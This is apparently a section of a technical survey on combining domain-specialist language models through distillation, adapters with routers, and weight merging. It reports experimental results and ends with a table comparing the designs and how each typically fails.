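Distilling from a stronger teacher can make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger and stronger model from outside the pipeline. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5 before distillation to 51.6, whereas the original specialist had raised it to 65.3. With a version of the loss that used the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4. The outside model often gave very low probabilities to what the student wrote, so its feedback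 mostly indicated what to avoid.

Specialists can also move too far from their shared starting model for a student to learn from them easily. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student learned well from a finance teacher trained by reinforcement learning but struggled with tool-use and medical teachers trained by imitation. It helped to start the student from the shared model plus a weighted combination of the teachers' weight changes.

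*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied six specialists, each trained by large-scale imitation and then reinforcement learning. On average, the specialists scored only 3.6 points higher than the student. Plain distillation recovered 30.0% of that gain, the best weight-merging method 42.3%, the approach from *No Pain, More Gain* 79.8%, and the paper's own recipe 97.0%. The gap between the two best methods is therefore about 0.6 points.

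The recipe has two stages. The main one recovered 91.3%, and a short second stage then concentrated on the specialist that the student still lagged behind. The researchers tested the parts of the main stage by changing one at a time:

| Part of the recipe | What replaced it | Loss in recovery (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the average of the student and all specialists | Start from the student | 19.9 |
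| Train on prompts that the specialist solves and the student does not | Random prompts | 13.9 |
| Give every specialist equal weight in the loss | Give every token equal weight | 30.6 |
| Use a frozen copy of the starting model as an extra teacher | No extra teacher | 30.5 |

When every token had equal weight, the specialists with the longest responses dominated. The frozen copy protects the model's existing abilities and needs prompts but no preference labels. It could therefore help a developer who has lost the old preference pairs but still has the old model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same safeguard in MiMo-V2.5.

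Other evidence favours simpler methods. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on the specialists' saved answers matched on-policy distillation, and merging weights recovered most of the gains. Liang and colleagues attribute such results to specialists that had stayed close to the student. They measure closeness by counting how many of a specialist's 32 most probable next tokens are also among the student's top 32. In their main experiment, the overlap ranged from 69% to 86%. A developer can measure this overlap before training and try merging first if it is high.

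### Prompts that belong to two domains

The dizziness question might come from either of two domains, while a request such as "Write a funny toast for my brother, who is recovering from heart surgery" belongs to two at once, since a good answer has to be both amusing and tactful. A gate whose weights must add up to 1 may split the weight evenly between two domains for both prompts, although the dizziness question calls for caution and the toast calls for both humor and tact in full.

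Independent weights let a router apply several adapters at full strength at once. The Brainstacks router gave a question about body mass index a weight of 1.0 for medicine, 1.0 for maths and 0.59 for chat. But two adapters at full strength can change the model's behaviour too much, so the developer has to test the combination. For a request such as a toast, which needs both humour and tact, criteria written for the prompt are more direct because they can include both.

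Distillation usually assigns such a prompt to one specialist. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), which has four, each response is graded only by its assigned teacher, as in Solar Open 2. Beam instead selects a teacher for each response, so a developer could split the toast's responses between a comedy specialist and a medical one. If a share *w* goes to the first, the best next-token distribution for the student, given the same text so far, is

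$$p(v) \propto q_1(v)^{w}\, q_2(v)^{1-w}$$

where *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> are the specialists' probabilities. Suppose the next word can either begin a joke or not. The comedy specialist gives the joke 50%, the medical one gives it 0.1%, and each grades half of the responses. The student should then give the joke about 3%, not the 25% that an ordinary average would suggest. Splitting the responses therefore favours whichever specialist is stricter, which is useful for safety but could leave the toast without any humour.

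The combined prompts in MORA are easier because each contains two separate requests, which the answer can address one at a time. For requests like the toast, the developer needs people to judge complete answers. These requests also need their own test set, since a model can score well in each domain and still fail when one request involves both.

### Choosing a design

If all the data is available and the domain is clear from the prompt, training one network jointly is the simplest choice. Labels or weights in the input are better when the same prompt needs different answers for different users. Distillation suits teams that train specialist models separately, while adapters suit developers who often add or remove domains. Alignment vectors are useful for quick experiments if the developer tests every domain after each change.

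| Design | Must someone identify the task at use? | Cost of adding a set | Can the weights change later? | Typical failure and how it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network that infers the standard | No, if the prompt reveals it | Retrain on everything, or add a stage and risk forgetting | No | It applies the wrong standard to unclear prompts, such as joking with a patient |
| Labels or weights in the input | Yes, the app or user supplies them | Retrain with examples of the new label | Yes, within the range used in training | It ignores the input, so answers barely change between settings |
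| Adapters with a router | No, the router estimates it | Train an adapter and update the router | Yes, by changing the router's weights | Too many adapters switch on, and one domain's style or gibberish appears in another |
| Added weight differences | No, but one setting applies to every prompt | Train one model and search for new coefficients | Yes, without retraining | One domain's setting spills over, so the model refuses questions in another |
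| Distilled specialists | No, only during training | Train a specialist and distil again | No | A specialist is too different, so its domain stalls or falls below the starting score |
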